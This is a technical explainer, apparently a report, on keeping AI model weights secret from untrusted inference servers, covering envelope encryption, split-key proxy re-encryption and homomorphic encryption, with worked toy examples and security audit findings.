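# Protecting model weights on untrusted inference servers with encrypted computation

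## Why are model weights exposed on someone else's server?

The weights of an AI model, which many papers call parameters, are the numbers that its training produces. The trained model consists of these weights and an architecture, the plan of which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. Anyone who has both can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Training a large model is expensive, but copying its weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

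A company that wants to serve its model from machines it does not own has to put the weights on those machines. The operator, or an intruder in the operator's systems, may then be able to copy the weights. Copying leaves the original untouched, so the owner may never notice, and cannot recover the copy by changing passwords or contracts later. Encrypted computation is meant to prevent this mathematically by letting the server run the model without ever holding the weights in readable form.

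### What the server does with the weights

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Most of the work consists of multiplying lists of numbers (vectors) by tables of numbers (matrices). Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs:

```
W = |  2    -1 |      x = | 4 |
    | 0.5    3 |          | 1 |

Wx = | 2×4 + (-1)×1 |  =  | 7 |
     | 0.5×4 + 3×1  |     | 5 |
```

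The four entries of W are weights, and x is the user's input converted into numbers. The server needs 2 and −1 to compute the 7, and 0.5 and 3 to compute the 5. If the next user sends (1, 2), the server uses the same four weights to compute (0, 6.5). A real network then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own matrix.

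A language model runs through all its layers for every token (a word or a piece of one) it produces, because each token depends on the ones before it. The server therefore needs the weights the whole time it is generating an answer. Some large models use only part of their weights for any one token, but that part changes from token to token, so the full set must stay available.

A server can't get usable results by multiplying with weights that are encrypted with an ordinary cipher. Suppose the cipher turns the weight 2 into 9,417. Multiplying that by the input 4 gives 37,668, which decrypts to noise, not 8. Homomorphic encryption is the exception, because it is designed so that arithmetic on the encrypted numbers carries over to the numbers underneath. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, the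 developer of the Claude models, dismisses it in a footnote as too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The paper concludes that full decryption is necessary.

The same paper puts today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. In a model that uses every weight for every token, each weight takes part in at least one multiplication per token. If a protective scheme adds work to each multiplication, the server must do that extra work hundreds of billions of times for roughly each word of the answer.

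### Three parties who do not trust each other

*PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018), which describes an early system for protected inference, gives the example of a medical company with a model that identifies diseases from radiological images. The company has no data centre and wants to sell the service to hospitals worldwide through a cloud provider. It wants to keep the model's weights secret because they are its intellectual property, and the hospitals want to keep their patients' images secret. Neither wants to trust the cloud provider or the other party with its secrets.

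Pattern Labs and Anthropic state the general version, with three parties:

- The **model owner** wants to keep the weights and the architecture from both of the others. This is usually the company that trained the model, but it can also be one that adapted somebody else's model with its own proprietary data.
- The **user** wants to keep the inputs and the outputs from both of the others.
- The **server operator** wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot see the weights or the data.

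A server operator may want to be unable to see its customers' secrets, because this can attract customers who would otherwise stay away. The operator may supply bare machines on which the model owner builds a service, or run the whole inference service itself.

Proposals differ in how much of the model they keep secret. Grover and colleagues treated the architecture as public and encrypted only the weights, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both hidden. The weights matter more for the question here, because someone with only the architecture would still have to pay to train the model.

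When a company runs its model on its own machines, it keeps control of the weights, and only the user has to worry about the operator. If someone else runs the machines, the company has to worry too, because its weights are exposed to that operator.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Most companies already encrypt their valuable files, but that doesn't protect the data while it is being processed. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body for hardware-based protection, distinguishes between data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being processed). Protection for the first two is now common, and the consortium calls the third "the new frontier".

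In a normal deployment, the owner encrypts the weights file and uploads it to the operator's storage, so a thief who takes the disk gets only ciphertext (data in encrypted form). The file then crosses the data centre's network over an encrypted connection, which protects it from wiretaps. When the inference program starts, it decrypts the file, loads the plaintext (the readable numbers) into the machine's memory and sends it to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying. Neither kind of encryption protects this decrypted copy, so the weights are now readable on the server, where the owner wanted to keep them secret.

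The consortium lists the parties that might read data in use on an ordinary machine: other applications on the host, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), system administrators, service providers, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. Any of them with enough privilege to dump the memory can obtain the model.

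The exposure can be reduced considerably without computing on encrypted weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted in storage and only a small, closely reviewed loader program decrypts them. The weights still exist in plaintext, but in fewer places, because the rest of the inference server never handles them unencrypted. Anthropic wrote that it would still rely on its compute providers for now to secure the physical data centre and the hypervisor software, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established.

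### Keys, and keys that lock other keys

Ordinary encryption is either symmetric or public-key, and later methods borrow from both. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), often with a 256-bit key. It is fast, and the ciphertext is hardly larger than the plaintext, but the sender and recipient must first find a way to share the key. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a mathematically linked pair of keys. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps the other private, since it is needed to decrypt. Public-key encryption is slower and produces larger ciphertexts.

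Nobody wants to put two terabytes of weights through the slow method. The usual habit is to combine the two, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls the combination envelope encryption when one key locks another. The sender makes a fresh symmetric key, the data key, and encrypts the large file with it. Then the sender encrypts the data key under a second key:

```
ciphertext    = Encrypt(data key, weights file)
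encrypted key = Encrypt(second key, data key)
```

The two results can be stored together, since the encrypted (or "wrapped") key is useless without the second key. If the second key is a recipient's public key, the sender needs no prior shared secret. This practice is as old as public-key cryptography, according to *Hybrid Public Key Encryption*, an internet specification by Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues. The specification's own scheme differs slightly because it generates the symmetric key and its wrapped form in a single step.

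To supply fifty servers, an owner encrypts the two-terabyte file of model weights only once, then wraps the 32-byte data key fifty times, once with each server's public key. The owner can change who may open the file by re-wrapping the key, without re-encrypting the weights.

A wrapped (encrypted) key protects the weights only until somebody unwraps it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes an example with an encrypted model in a rented cloud. The cloud machine creates a pair of keys and sends out the public one. A key service checks evidence of what the machine is running, wraps the model's decryption key for it and returns the wrapped key. The machine unwraps the key and decrypts the model, which is then "ready for use". The model is now in plaintext, so its protection from the operator depends on the hardware's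 isolation rather than the cipher.

Many owners leave the second key with a key-management service run by the same cloud company that stores the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account there can find the encrypted file, edit the policy that controls who may decrypt it, and then decrypt it. An attacker without a key can still steal the ciphertext and store it, hoping to break it years later.

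### How badly might the server behave?

A claim that a method "protects the weights" means little until one knows against whom. Cryptographers usually work with two kinds of server.

An **honest-but-curious** server follows the protocol but keeps and studies everything that passes through it. A **malicious** server may also break the protocol. It might return made-up answers to save electricity, swap the model for one that needs less computation, feed in inputs chosen to reveal something about the weights, or tamper with a ciphertext to see whether the recipient reports an error.

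With ordinary hosting, it hardly matters whether the operator is honest-but-curious or malicious, because even an honest-but-curious operator can copy the weights from memory while giving every user the correct answer on time. The distinction matters once the weights are hidden, because a scheme that is secure against a server that only observes may fail against one that tampers with the computation. Hiding data also does not guarantee a correct answer. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that homomorphic encryption cannot by itself ensure that the server has carried out the right operations.

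The other question is whether two or more parties **collude**, meaning that they pool what they know. Suppose the owner splits the weight 2 into a random number, 7,301, and the remainder, −7,299, and gives one to each of two servers. Neither operator can work out the weight from its own number, but together they can recover it by adding the two. A user can also collude with an operator, and in the on-premises case below, the user and the operator are the same company.

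Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their design that an attacker controls every machine and network connection outside the protected area, and each of the three parties treats the other two as threats. Grover and colleagues also treat the cloud provider as untrusted, because an outsider can exploit bugs in its software and gain control of the whole system even if the provider itself behaves well.

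### Three places where the question comes up

The most common case is a rented cloud. The operator is a large company with a contract and a reputation, so open theft by the company itself is perhaps the owner's smallest concern. A bribed administrator, a break-in or a compromised supplier is more plausible. Some owners instead use an edge provider, which runs smaller sites near users so that answers arrive faster, but this gives the owner more sites to worry about.

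A bank or ministry may run the model on the **customer's own premises**, often because it will not let its data leave. The customer is then both user and operator, so the risk of exposing its data to the operator largely disappears. The weights are at greater risk, because the customer has physical access to the hardware, potentially for years, without the model owner present.

The third setting is a **network of volunteer or paid machines**, which spreads inference over computers run by many strangers. One machine may hold the whole model or only a few layers. The model's owner has no serious contract with most of these operators and may not know who they are. One person can also register many machines under different names, so a guarantee that depends on operators not colluding is much weaker here than between two competing cloud companies. If the model's weights are already public, only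 the users' data needs protecting.

### Hiding the data and hiding the weights

These settings involve two separate goals. Grover and colleagues listed them as protecting the weights from the server and the users, and protecting each user's inputs and outputs from the server and the other users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call these goals independent and say that a system may meet either or both.

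Prompts and weights are also quite different things to hide. A prompt is usually a few kilobytes and new each time, and a leak harms the person who sent it. The weights run to terabytes and stay the same for months, and a single leak exposes them permanently.

A method can protect the user's prompts without protecting the model weights, or the reverse. *Confidential Prompting* (2024) mentions an arrangement in which users hide their prompts from the model provider by running the model in their own protected virtual machine, but this does not keep the model secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a setup in which the operator decrypts the prompts and forwards them to the protected area, so it can read the user's data but not the weights.

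| Arrangement | User's data | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting, with storage and connections encrypted | Operator can read them | Operator can read them |
| User runs the model in a protected machine of its own | Hidden from the model owner | Exposed to the user |
| Protected area for the model, prompts decrypted outside it | Operator can read them | Hidden from the operator |
| Prompt encrypted homomorphically, weights left in the clear | Hidden from the server | Server can read them |

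Most published work on encrypted inference belongs in the last row. In the toy layer, the user would encrypt the 4 and the 1, and the server would multiply them by weights it can read (2, −1, 0.5 and 3). The security proofs cover the prompt, and the reported speeds depend on multiplying encrypted numbers by readable ones. Hiding the weights from the server requires a different proof and different arithmetic, so neither the security guarantee nor the timing carries over unchanged.

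## What does split-key re-encryption protect, and where does it stop?

Each time a server joins, the owner's data key has to be wrapped for it. The owner can do this directly, which means keeping a valuable secret key online, or leave it to a key service, which can then read every data key it handles. In proxy re-encryption, an intermediary called a proxy converts a ciphertext that only the owner can open into one that the new server can open, and the proxy's operator never sees the contents. Split-key re-encryption requires several proxies to do this conversion together.

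Split-key re-encryption controls who may decrypt the weights. It does not allow computation on encrypted weights, so the server that runs the model has them in plaintext.

### The 1998 scheme in small numbers

Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss introduced the idea in *Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography* (1998). Their scheme is a variant of ElGamal encryption, a public-key method that relies on arithmetic with remainders. It is easy to raise a number to a power and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the exponent from that remainder.

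All parties share a prime p and a base g. The owner has a secret a and publishes g^a. The receiver, which here is the server that will run the model, has a secret b and publishes g^b. To encrypt a message m for the owner, the sender picks a fresh random number r and computes two parts:

```
ciphertext = (m·g^r, g^(ar))
```

The first part hides m by multiplying it by g^r. To recover m, the owner raises the second part to the power 1/a, which gives g^r, and then divides the first part by g^r.

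The recipient's key appears only in the second part, so changing the recipient means replacing a with b in that one exponent. The proxy does this by raising the second part to the power b/a, which is the re-encryption key:

```
(g^(ar))^(b/a) = g^(br)
```

A toy example uses p = 23 and g = 2. Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, and exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Dividing by 3 in an exponent then means multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

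```
owner's secret a = 3, receiver's secret b = 4, random r = 5, message m = 8

first part            8 × 2^5  = 256       → 3    (mod 23)
second part           2^(3×5)  = 32,768    → 16   (mod 23)
re-encryption key     4/3      = 4 × 4     → 5    (mod 11)
proxy computes        16^5     = 1,048,576 → 6    (mod 23)

before: (3, 16)       after: (3, 6)

receiver              6^(1/4)  = 6^3 = 216 → 9    (mod 23)
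                      3/9      = 3 × 18    → 8    (mod 23)
```

The proxy has handled 3, 16, 5 and 6, but not the message 8. Anyone could break this example by trying all the exponents, so real systems use numbers at least hundreds of bits long. Blaze and colleagues argued that recovering the message is then at least as hard as the Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard hard problem in cryptography, even for someone with the re-encryption key. They therefore thought the owner could publish this key and let untrusted machines apply it.

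But a receiver who knows b = 4 and learns the re-encryption key 5 can compute the owner's secret key as 4/5 modulo 11, which is 4 × 9 = 36, or 3. That key decrypts everything anyone has ever encrypted for the owner. Blaze and colleagues pointed this out, but they assumed that the owner trusts the receiver unconditionally, since the receiver is supposed to read the owner's messages anyway. That assumption suits model owners poorly, because the receiving server is the machine they trust least.

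Anyone with the re-encryption key can also use its inverse to turn the receiver's ciphertexts into the owner's. In the example, the inverse of 5 modulo 11 is 9, and 6^9 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23.

### Splitting the re-encryption key

The owner can prevent any single proxy from leaking the key by never giving the whole of it to one. Suppose the owner splits the 5 into shares of 2 and 3 and sends one to each of two proxies. Each proxy raises the 16 to the power of its own share:

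```
proxy 1:    16^2 = 256   → 3   (mod 23)
proxy 2:    16^3 = 4,096 → 2   (mod 23)
receiver:   3 × 2 = 6
```

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is the same 6 that a single proxy would have returned. The receiver decrypts as before and gets 8.

One share alone reveals nothing about the key, as with a weight split between two servers. The receiver sees the two answers, 3 and 2, but can't compute the shares from them when the numbers are of realistic size. To learn the owner's secret, the receiver now needs the help of both operators, whereas one bribe or break-in used to be enough. *Improved Proxy Re-encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage* (Ateniese, Fu and colleagues, 2006) credits an early version of this idea to a 1999 protocol by Jakobsson, in which the owner's keys stay safe as long as some of the proxies are honest.

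If both operators hand over their shares, the receiver adds them to get 5 and computes a = 3 as before. Splitting therefore helps only if different people run the proxies. It also makes the service more fragile, because the service stops if either proxy is switched off, and the receiver gets the wrong data key if either returns a wrong answer. For example, if the first proxy returns 4 instead of 3, the product is 8 and the receiver decrypts the message as 12. The arithmetic doesn't show which proxy returned the wrong answer.

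Above all, splitting does nothing against a receiver who follows the rules, because such a receiver gets the 8 without colluding with anybody.

### One-way keys, and what collusion still yields

Ateniese and colleagues, who had presented a first version of their work at a conference in 2005, set out to fix the algebra itself. Their schemes use a pairing, a function e that takes two group elements and multiplies their exponents, so that e(g^x, g^y) = e(g, g)^(xy). Writing Z for e(g, g), their main scheme works roughly as follows:

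```
receiver's public key       g^b
re-encryption key           (g^b)^a = g^(ab)
ciphertext for the owner    (g^r, m·Z^(ar))
proxy computes              e(g^r, g^(ab)) = Z^(abr)
receiver computes           (Z^(abr))^(1/b) = Z^(ar), and divides it out
```

The owner can make the re-encryption key from its own secret and the receiver's public key, whereas the 1998 scheme needs both parties' secrets. The new key also works in only one direction. In the full scheme, each party has one secret for passing on access and another for accepting it, and the b above is a secret for accepting access.

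If the receiver and the proxy's operator collude, they can use g^(ab) and b to compute g^a, but not a. Ateniese and colleagues call this collusion "safe" (their quotation marks), but their table of properties specifies that only the master secret key is safe. With g^a, the colluders can compute e(g^r, g^a) = Z^(ar) and decrypt every ciphertext that the owner made for re-encryption. The owner can also encrypt messages in a second form that no proxy can convert, and those messages remain safe. So does the owner's signing key, if it is the same a.

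The colluders can decrypt the data keys that a model owner wants to protect. The owner would do better to create a separate key pair for each model, so that a leak involving one model doesn't expose the others.

Egorov, Wilkison and Nuñez (2017) did not prioritize collusion resistance in *NuCypher KMS*. They argued that anyone who holds both the re-encryption key and the receiver's secret key can read the owner's data under any of these schemes, so collusion resistance matters only when the owner uses the same key pair for something else. They also warned that most of the schemes they reviewed, including those of 1998 and 2006, have been proven secure only against chosen-plaintext attacks. Those proofs do not cover an attacker who alters ciphertexts and watches how the receiver reacts.

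### From every proxy to a threshold

NuCypher, the company behind that paper, wanted to run re-encryption as a public service on a network of strangers' machines. Each operator would deposit tokens, earn fees for re-encrypting and lose the deposit for cheating. Egorov and colleagues split keys because a node might re-encrypt at once when told to wait for a date or a payment. In their "m-of-m" arrangement, the owner makes m shares, all m nodes must take part, and the receiver combines the results. An early release then requires all m operators and the receiver to be dishonest.

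The same paper suggested that a threshold would suit the task better, and the company adopted one in its Umbral scheme. David Nuñez's specification of the scheme, NuCypher's *umbral-doc*, borrows from Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 method in which the shares are points on a curve. For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. To share the toy key 5 among three proxies, the owner picks a random slope, say 4, and computes 5 + 4x modulo 11 at x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives the shares 9, 2 and 6. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key.

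The receiver can combine the proxies' answers without anyone putting the key back together:

```
proxy 1:   16^9 → 8        proxy 2:   16^2 → 3        proxy 3:   16^6 → 4     (mod 23)

proxies 1 and 2:   8^2 / 3    → 6
proxies 2 and 3:   3^3 / 4^2  → 6
```

Umbral's own formulas are longer. Nuñez also made re-encryption one-way, let the owner create the key without the receiver's secret, and made the proxies' answers verifiable, which addresses the wrong-answer problem above.

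Requiring only a threshold of proxies keeps the service running when some are offline, but it weakens secrecy. If there are five proxies and all five are required, one honest operator can block a release. If any three are enough, three corrupt operators can serve a receiver whose access should have ended, and at least three honest operators must delete their shares before withdrawal is certain.

### What the auditors found

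NuCypher hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the code before launch. Smith and Perez (2018) report on the twelve person-week review in *NuCypher Security Assessment*. They judged pyUmbral, the Python reference implementation, to be of high quality overall. Its main weakness was that it let programmers choose their own elliptic curves, including insecure ones.

The network around the library did worse. They listed 14 problems with it, 6 of them high-severity. One was that the network had no way to check whether a node was doing its job, so a node could return random numbers and still collect tokens. Smith and Perez estimated that if 3,000 of a network's 9,000 nodes were fake and three-quarters of the chosen proxies had to answer, re-encryption would fail a quarter of the time. Egorov and colleagues had proposed catching such nodes with test requests that look like real ones, but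 the software had no working version of this.

Another serious finding was that dishonest nodes could collude. Because users were not anonymous, nodes could find out whose key they held shares of and pool those shares, which the auditors warned could expose users' private keys. They recommended pseudonyms for everyone. Egorov and colleagues had also counted on anonymity to make collusion harder, but had left it until after the first release. Pseudonyms would probably do little to protect a model owner, because the receiving server contacts the proxies itself and so knows which ones to approach about colluding.

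A deposit deters an operator only if it is worth more than the bribe. A deposit may be large enough to protect personal photos, but an attacker could justify a very large bribe for the weights of a leading model.

Trail of Bits' *NuCypher* (2019) describes a second review, mostly of the network's contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which found seven more issues, two of them high-severity. In 2022 NuCypher merged with another network, Keep, to form the Threshold Network. The Umbral code is still public, but the latest release of its Rust version listed on Lib.rs (2023), a catalogue of software packages, is from 1 August 2023.

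### A weights file, step by step

Ateniese and colleagues built a file system on their scheme, and a model owner could use almost the same design:

1. The owner encrypts the weights file, wraps the data key under its own public key and uploads both to a storage provider. The matching secret key stays offline.
2. A new inference server sends its public key. If the owner approves the server, it computes a re-encryption key, splits it and sends one share to each proxy, along with the conditions for using it.
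3. The server downloads the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. It sends only the wrapped key to the proxies.
4. Each proxy checks the conditions, applies its share and returns the result.
5. The server combines the results, opens the data key with its own secret, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory.

| Who | What they hold | Can they read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage provider or network operator | Encrypted file, wrapped data key | No |
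| Too few proxies to re-encrypt | Some shares | No |
| All the proxies, without an approved server | The whole re-encryption key | No |
| Approved server, while it has access | The data key | Yes |
| Formerly approved server that kept nothing, with enough proxies | The re-encryption key and its own secret | Yes |

The third row shows the main improvement over an ordinary key service, where, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic pointed out, an attacker with the owner's account only has to edit a policy to gain access. With split-key re-encryption, an attacker who takes over every proxy gets only keys that re-encrypt for approved servers. Approving another server requires the owner's secret key, which is kept offline. However, an attacker who also steals an approved server's secret key can decrypt the weights.

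The owner can attach conditions to each re-encryption key, such as a time period or a completed payment, and can end access by telling the proxies to delete their shares. Cryptography does not force the proxies' operators to enforce the conditions or delete the shares, so the owner has to trust them to do both. Egorov and colleagues acknowledged that they still trusted the proxies to control how long they store a re-encryption key.

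Re-encryption also helps when the owner wants to replace its key pair. In schemes that allow repeated re-encryption, such as the 1998 scheme, a proxy can convert all the wrapped data keys from the old key to the new one without changing the encrypted weights.

### Why the extra cost is small

The proxies work only on the 32-byte data key, so the model's size hardly affects their workload. Ateniese and colleagues measured re-encryption times on ordinary computers of that era, including a Pentium 4 server. With their larger parameters, the server took 26.7 milliseconds to re-encrypt one key, the receiver took 3.4 milliseconds to decrypt the result, and the network round trip added 13 milliseconds.

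The time re-encryption adds depends on the number of keys. When the researchers read 1,000 small files that each had its own key, re-encryption added 44 seconds. Reading a single 40-megabyte file with one key took no measurable extra time. They also tried a separate key for every 8-kilobyte block of that file, which required 5,124 re-encryptions, and called the overhead prohibitive for large files.

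Re-encrypting the single data key of a two-terabyte weights file for fifty machines would take about 1.3 seconds in total on that old server. If each 8-kilobyte block had its own key, re-encryption would take about 75 days per machine. A model owner has little reason to use so many keys, since each machine needs the whole file anyway.

This overhead occurs once, when a server fetches the model. Afterwards the weights are no longer encrypted, so the server multiplies ordinary numbers at full speed and users notice no delay in their answers.

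### Keys copied for later

Ending a server's access stops it from obtaining more data keys, but can't erase keys its operator has already saved. Egorov and colleagues describe a "key scraping" attack, in which a recipient, while it still has permission, asks the proxies to re-encrypt every data key it can find. It doesn't have to download much of the data then. Months later, after its access has ended, it can fetch the encrypted files and decrypt them with the saved keys.

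A model is an easy target because one 32-byte key decrypts the whole file. Copying two terabytes out of a data centre may attract attention, but the key is short enough to write down. A former recipient who kept the key can recover the model if they can still reach the encrypted weights in storage.

As a remedy, Egorov and colleagues propose an all-or-nothing transformation, citing 2017 work by Myers and Shull. The owner scrambles the file so that nobody can decrypt any part of it without having all of it. A recipient can then no longer save the key and decrypt selected pieces of the file later. To withdraw access, the owner can encrypt a small part of the stored file again under a new key, instead of all two terabytes. Somebody with only the old key can't recover that part and therefore can't recover the rest.

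Re-encryption protects against a recipient who saved the keys but not the data. An inference server has to download and decrypt the whole file before it can answer its first request, so its operator can keep the ciphertext, the key or the decrypted weights.

Time-limited keys have the same limitation. Ateniese and colleagues designed a variant in which a delegation covers only messages encrypted during a set period, and one public update ends all earlier delegations. This suits e-mail, where new messages keep arriving, but an operator that loses access to future versions of a model still has the version it was running.

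### The server that runs the model

Ateniese and colleagues discussed a hospital that lets a pharmacy decrypt its patients' files. They wanted a scheme in which the pharmacy could not pass this ability on to a drug company without giving away its own secret key, but they knew of none. They noted that even such a scheme would not prevent the pharmacy from decrypting the files and forwarding the plaintext.

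Like the pharmacy, the operator of an untrusted inference server receives the data key legitimately. More proxies or a higher threshold would make no difference, because the operator no longer needs the proxies once it has the key. The owner could instruct the proxies to serve only hardware that proves which program it is running, but the protection would then come from the hardware, as in NIST's rented-cloud example.

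Re-encryption is therefore most useful when the machines that store or pass on a model are not the ones that run it. An owner could leave encrypted copies with storage companies or on volunteers' computers, and release the data key only to a few trusted servers. If the owner trusts none of the servers that run the model, it cannot safely release the key.

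## How can a server compute with weights it cannot read?

Homomorphic encryption (HE) removes the need to release the data key, because it lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without a decryption key and return an encrypted answer. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle run a whole model this way. But many of the multiplications take more computation when the weights are encrypted than when only the user's prompt is.

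### Adding and multiplying without the key

Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014), in *Crypto-Nets*, an early proposal for neural networks on encrypted data, give the definition. If E encrypts, D decrypts, and ⊕ and ⊗ are operations on ciphertexts, then

```
D(E(m1) ⊕ E(m2)) = m1 + m2
D(E(m1) ⊗ E(m2)) = m1 × m2
```

Neither ⊕ nor ⊗ uses the secret key, so anyone holding the ciphertexts can apply them. A server can chain them to evaluate any polynomial (a formula built from additions and multiplications) up to some limit on its complexity. A scheme without this limit is called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Rivest and colleagues proposed the idea of computing on encrypted data in 1978, and Craig Gentry found the first FHE scheme in 2009.

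The equations hold whether m1 is a weight or part of a prompt. Xie and colleagues wanted to protect the user's data, but in proving that an encrypted network can exist, they also replaced the network's constants, including its weights, with encrypted versions.

### Encrypted weights, readable input

Suppose the owner encrypts the weights 2 and −3, and the server holds the user's input, 5 and 1, in readable form. The correct result is 2×5 + (−3)×1 = 7.

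A toy scheme shows how the server gets there. It has the same structure as the schemes used for neural networks, but with single numbers in place of long polynomials. All arithmetic is modulo one million, so only the last six digits count. The owner's secret key is s = 321. To encrypt m, the owner multiplies it by a scale of 100, adds a small random error called noise, picks a random a, and computes b so that

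```
b + a·s = 100·m + noise     (mod 1,000,000)
```

The ciphertext is the pair (b, a):

```
E(2)  = (77,723, 52,718)     b + 321a → 201        (200 + noise of 1)
E(-3) = (66,036, 30,946)     b + 321a → -298       (-300 + noise of 2)
```

The server multiplies the first pair by 5 and the second by 1, then adds them:

```
b = 5 × 77,723 + 1 × 66,036 = 454,651
a = 5 × 52,718 + 1 × 30,946 = 294,536
```

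The owner decrypts this as 454,651 + 321 × 294,536 = 95,000,707 and keeps the last six digits, 000,707. Dividing by the scale gives 7.07, which rounds to 7. The server has handled only random-looking numbers and can't tell whether the result is 7 or −7.

The noise makes the scheme secure. Without it, anyone who knew what a ciphertext contained could solve the equation for s, or at least narrow it down to a few candidates. Real schemes have thousands of secret coefficients, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them from noisy equations. But the noise grows as the server computes. It started at 1 and 2, and the noise in the result is 5×1 + 1×2 = 7.

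### The next layer has no readable factor

Suppose the next layer multiplies this result by a weight of 4, which the owner has also encrypted. (The example skips a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because it would leave the 7 unchanged.) In the first layer the server could read the 5 and the 1. Here it can read neither the 4 nor the 7, because the 7 was computed from encrypted weights. *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, by the homomorphic encryption software company Zama, points out that the same happens in every later layer.

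With E(4) = (933,594, 81,205), which decrypts to 399, the server has to multiply one two-part ciphertext by another:

```
(b1 + a1·s)(b2 + a2·s) = b1b2 + (b1a2 + a1b2)·s + a1a2·s²

b1b2          → 445,694
b1a2 + a1b2   → 976,839
a1a2          → 795,880

445,694 + 321 × 976,839 + 321² × 795,880 → 282,093     (mod 1,000,000)
```

Both factors carried a scale of 100, so the owner divides by 10,000 and gets 28.2, close to the correct 28.

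Multiplying a ciphertext by the readable 5 took two ordinary multiplications, one for b and one for a. Multiplying two ciphertexts took four and left a three-part result that needs s² for decryption. The server reduces this result to two parts using an evaluation key, which the owner makes from the secret key without revealing it. This step, called key switching, takes extra time.

The literature calls these two operations **plaintext-ciphertext** and **ciphertext-ciphertext** multiplication. If the user had encrypted the 5 and the 1 and the owner had left the weights readable, the server could also have read the 4. Every multiplication by a weight would then have been plaintext-ciphertext, however many layers the network had.

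### Running out of room, and bootstrapping

After the second multiplication, the scale is 10,000 instead of 100. The server can bring it back to 100 by dividing both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100, which is called rescaling. That leaves about 2,821 modulo 10,000, which is still a good encryption of 28. But another multiplication by an encrypted 4 would produce about 1.1 million, which doesn't fit below 10,000, so the leading digits would be lost and the owner would get a wrong result when decrypting.

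Each rescaling uses up one "level", and a ciphertext starts with a fixed number of them. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a modulus chain with a depth of 37. Multiplying by an unencrypted fraction such as 0.5 also uses up a level, because the server must first scale the fraction up to a whole number.

This limit shaped the early work. If each of l layers applies a polynomial of degree d, the whole network is a polynomial of degree d^l, which is over four billion when d = 2 and l = 32. Xie and colleagues therefore suggested training a network with one or two hidden layers to imitate a deep one.

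Gentry introduced bootstrapping, which gets around the limit, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009). Decryption is itself a computation, which in the toy scheme means multiplying a by s, adding b and removing multiples of the modulus. If the server has an encryption of s, it can carry out these steps homomorphically. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with room for further multiplications, and the message stays encrypted throughout. Gentry proved that a scheme that can evaluate a slightly extended version of its own decryption can be turned into one that evaluates any computation.

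Bootstrapping is slow, so designers try to do it rarely and at points where there is little data to refresh. In the scheme most often used for neural networks, it also adds a small error of its own, according to Fan and colleagues.

### Thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

That scheme is CKKS, named after its inventors' initials and published by Cheon, Kim and colleagues (2016) in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. It treats noise as a rounding error, as the toy scheme did when it returned 7.07 for 7. Song, one of the inventors, describes the main idea as placing the noise after the message's significant figures. This suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors.

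CKKS also packs many numbers into one ciphertext by storing them as the values of a polynomial at fixed points. For example, 2x + 1 equals 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2, so it can store the pair (3, 5). Similarly, x + 1 can store (2, 3). Their product, 2x² + 3x + 1, equals 6 and 15 at the same points, so multiplying the polynomials once multiplies the two pairs entry by entry. Fan and colleagues use polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, which can store 32,768 numbers in positions called slots.

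The drawback is that slots don't mix. The server can multiply slot 1 by slot 1, but a matrix product also needs slot 1 multiplied by slot 2. To bring them together, the server rotates the whole vector, which needs another key switch. A common method goes through the diagonals of the matrix. For the toy layer at the start of this report:

```
W = | 2    -1 |      x = (4, 1)
    | 0.5   3 |

diagonals of W        (2, 3)    (-1, 0.5)
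x, and x rotated      (4, 1)    (1, 4)
slot-by-slot product  (8, 3)    (-1, 2)
sum                   (7, 5)
```

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 diagonals. Much research on encrypted inference is therefore about packing, which means arranging the numbers so that the server needs fewer rotations and can pass the output of one step straight to the next.

### Three arrangements

Homomorphic encryption can encrypt the owner's weights, the user's input, or both. In all three cases, the server must know the model's architecture to determine which operations to carry out.

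| What is encrypted | What the server can read | Multiplications involving weights | Who can decrypt the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | All the weights | Plaintext-ciphertext in every layer | The user |
| Weights only | The user's input | Plaintext-ciphertext in the first layer, ciphertext-ciphertext afterwards | Whoever holds the key for the weights, normally the owner |
| Input and weights | Neither | Ciphertext-ciphertext in every layer | The holder of a shared key, or owner and user together if each has a key |

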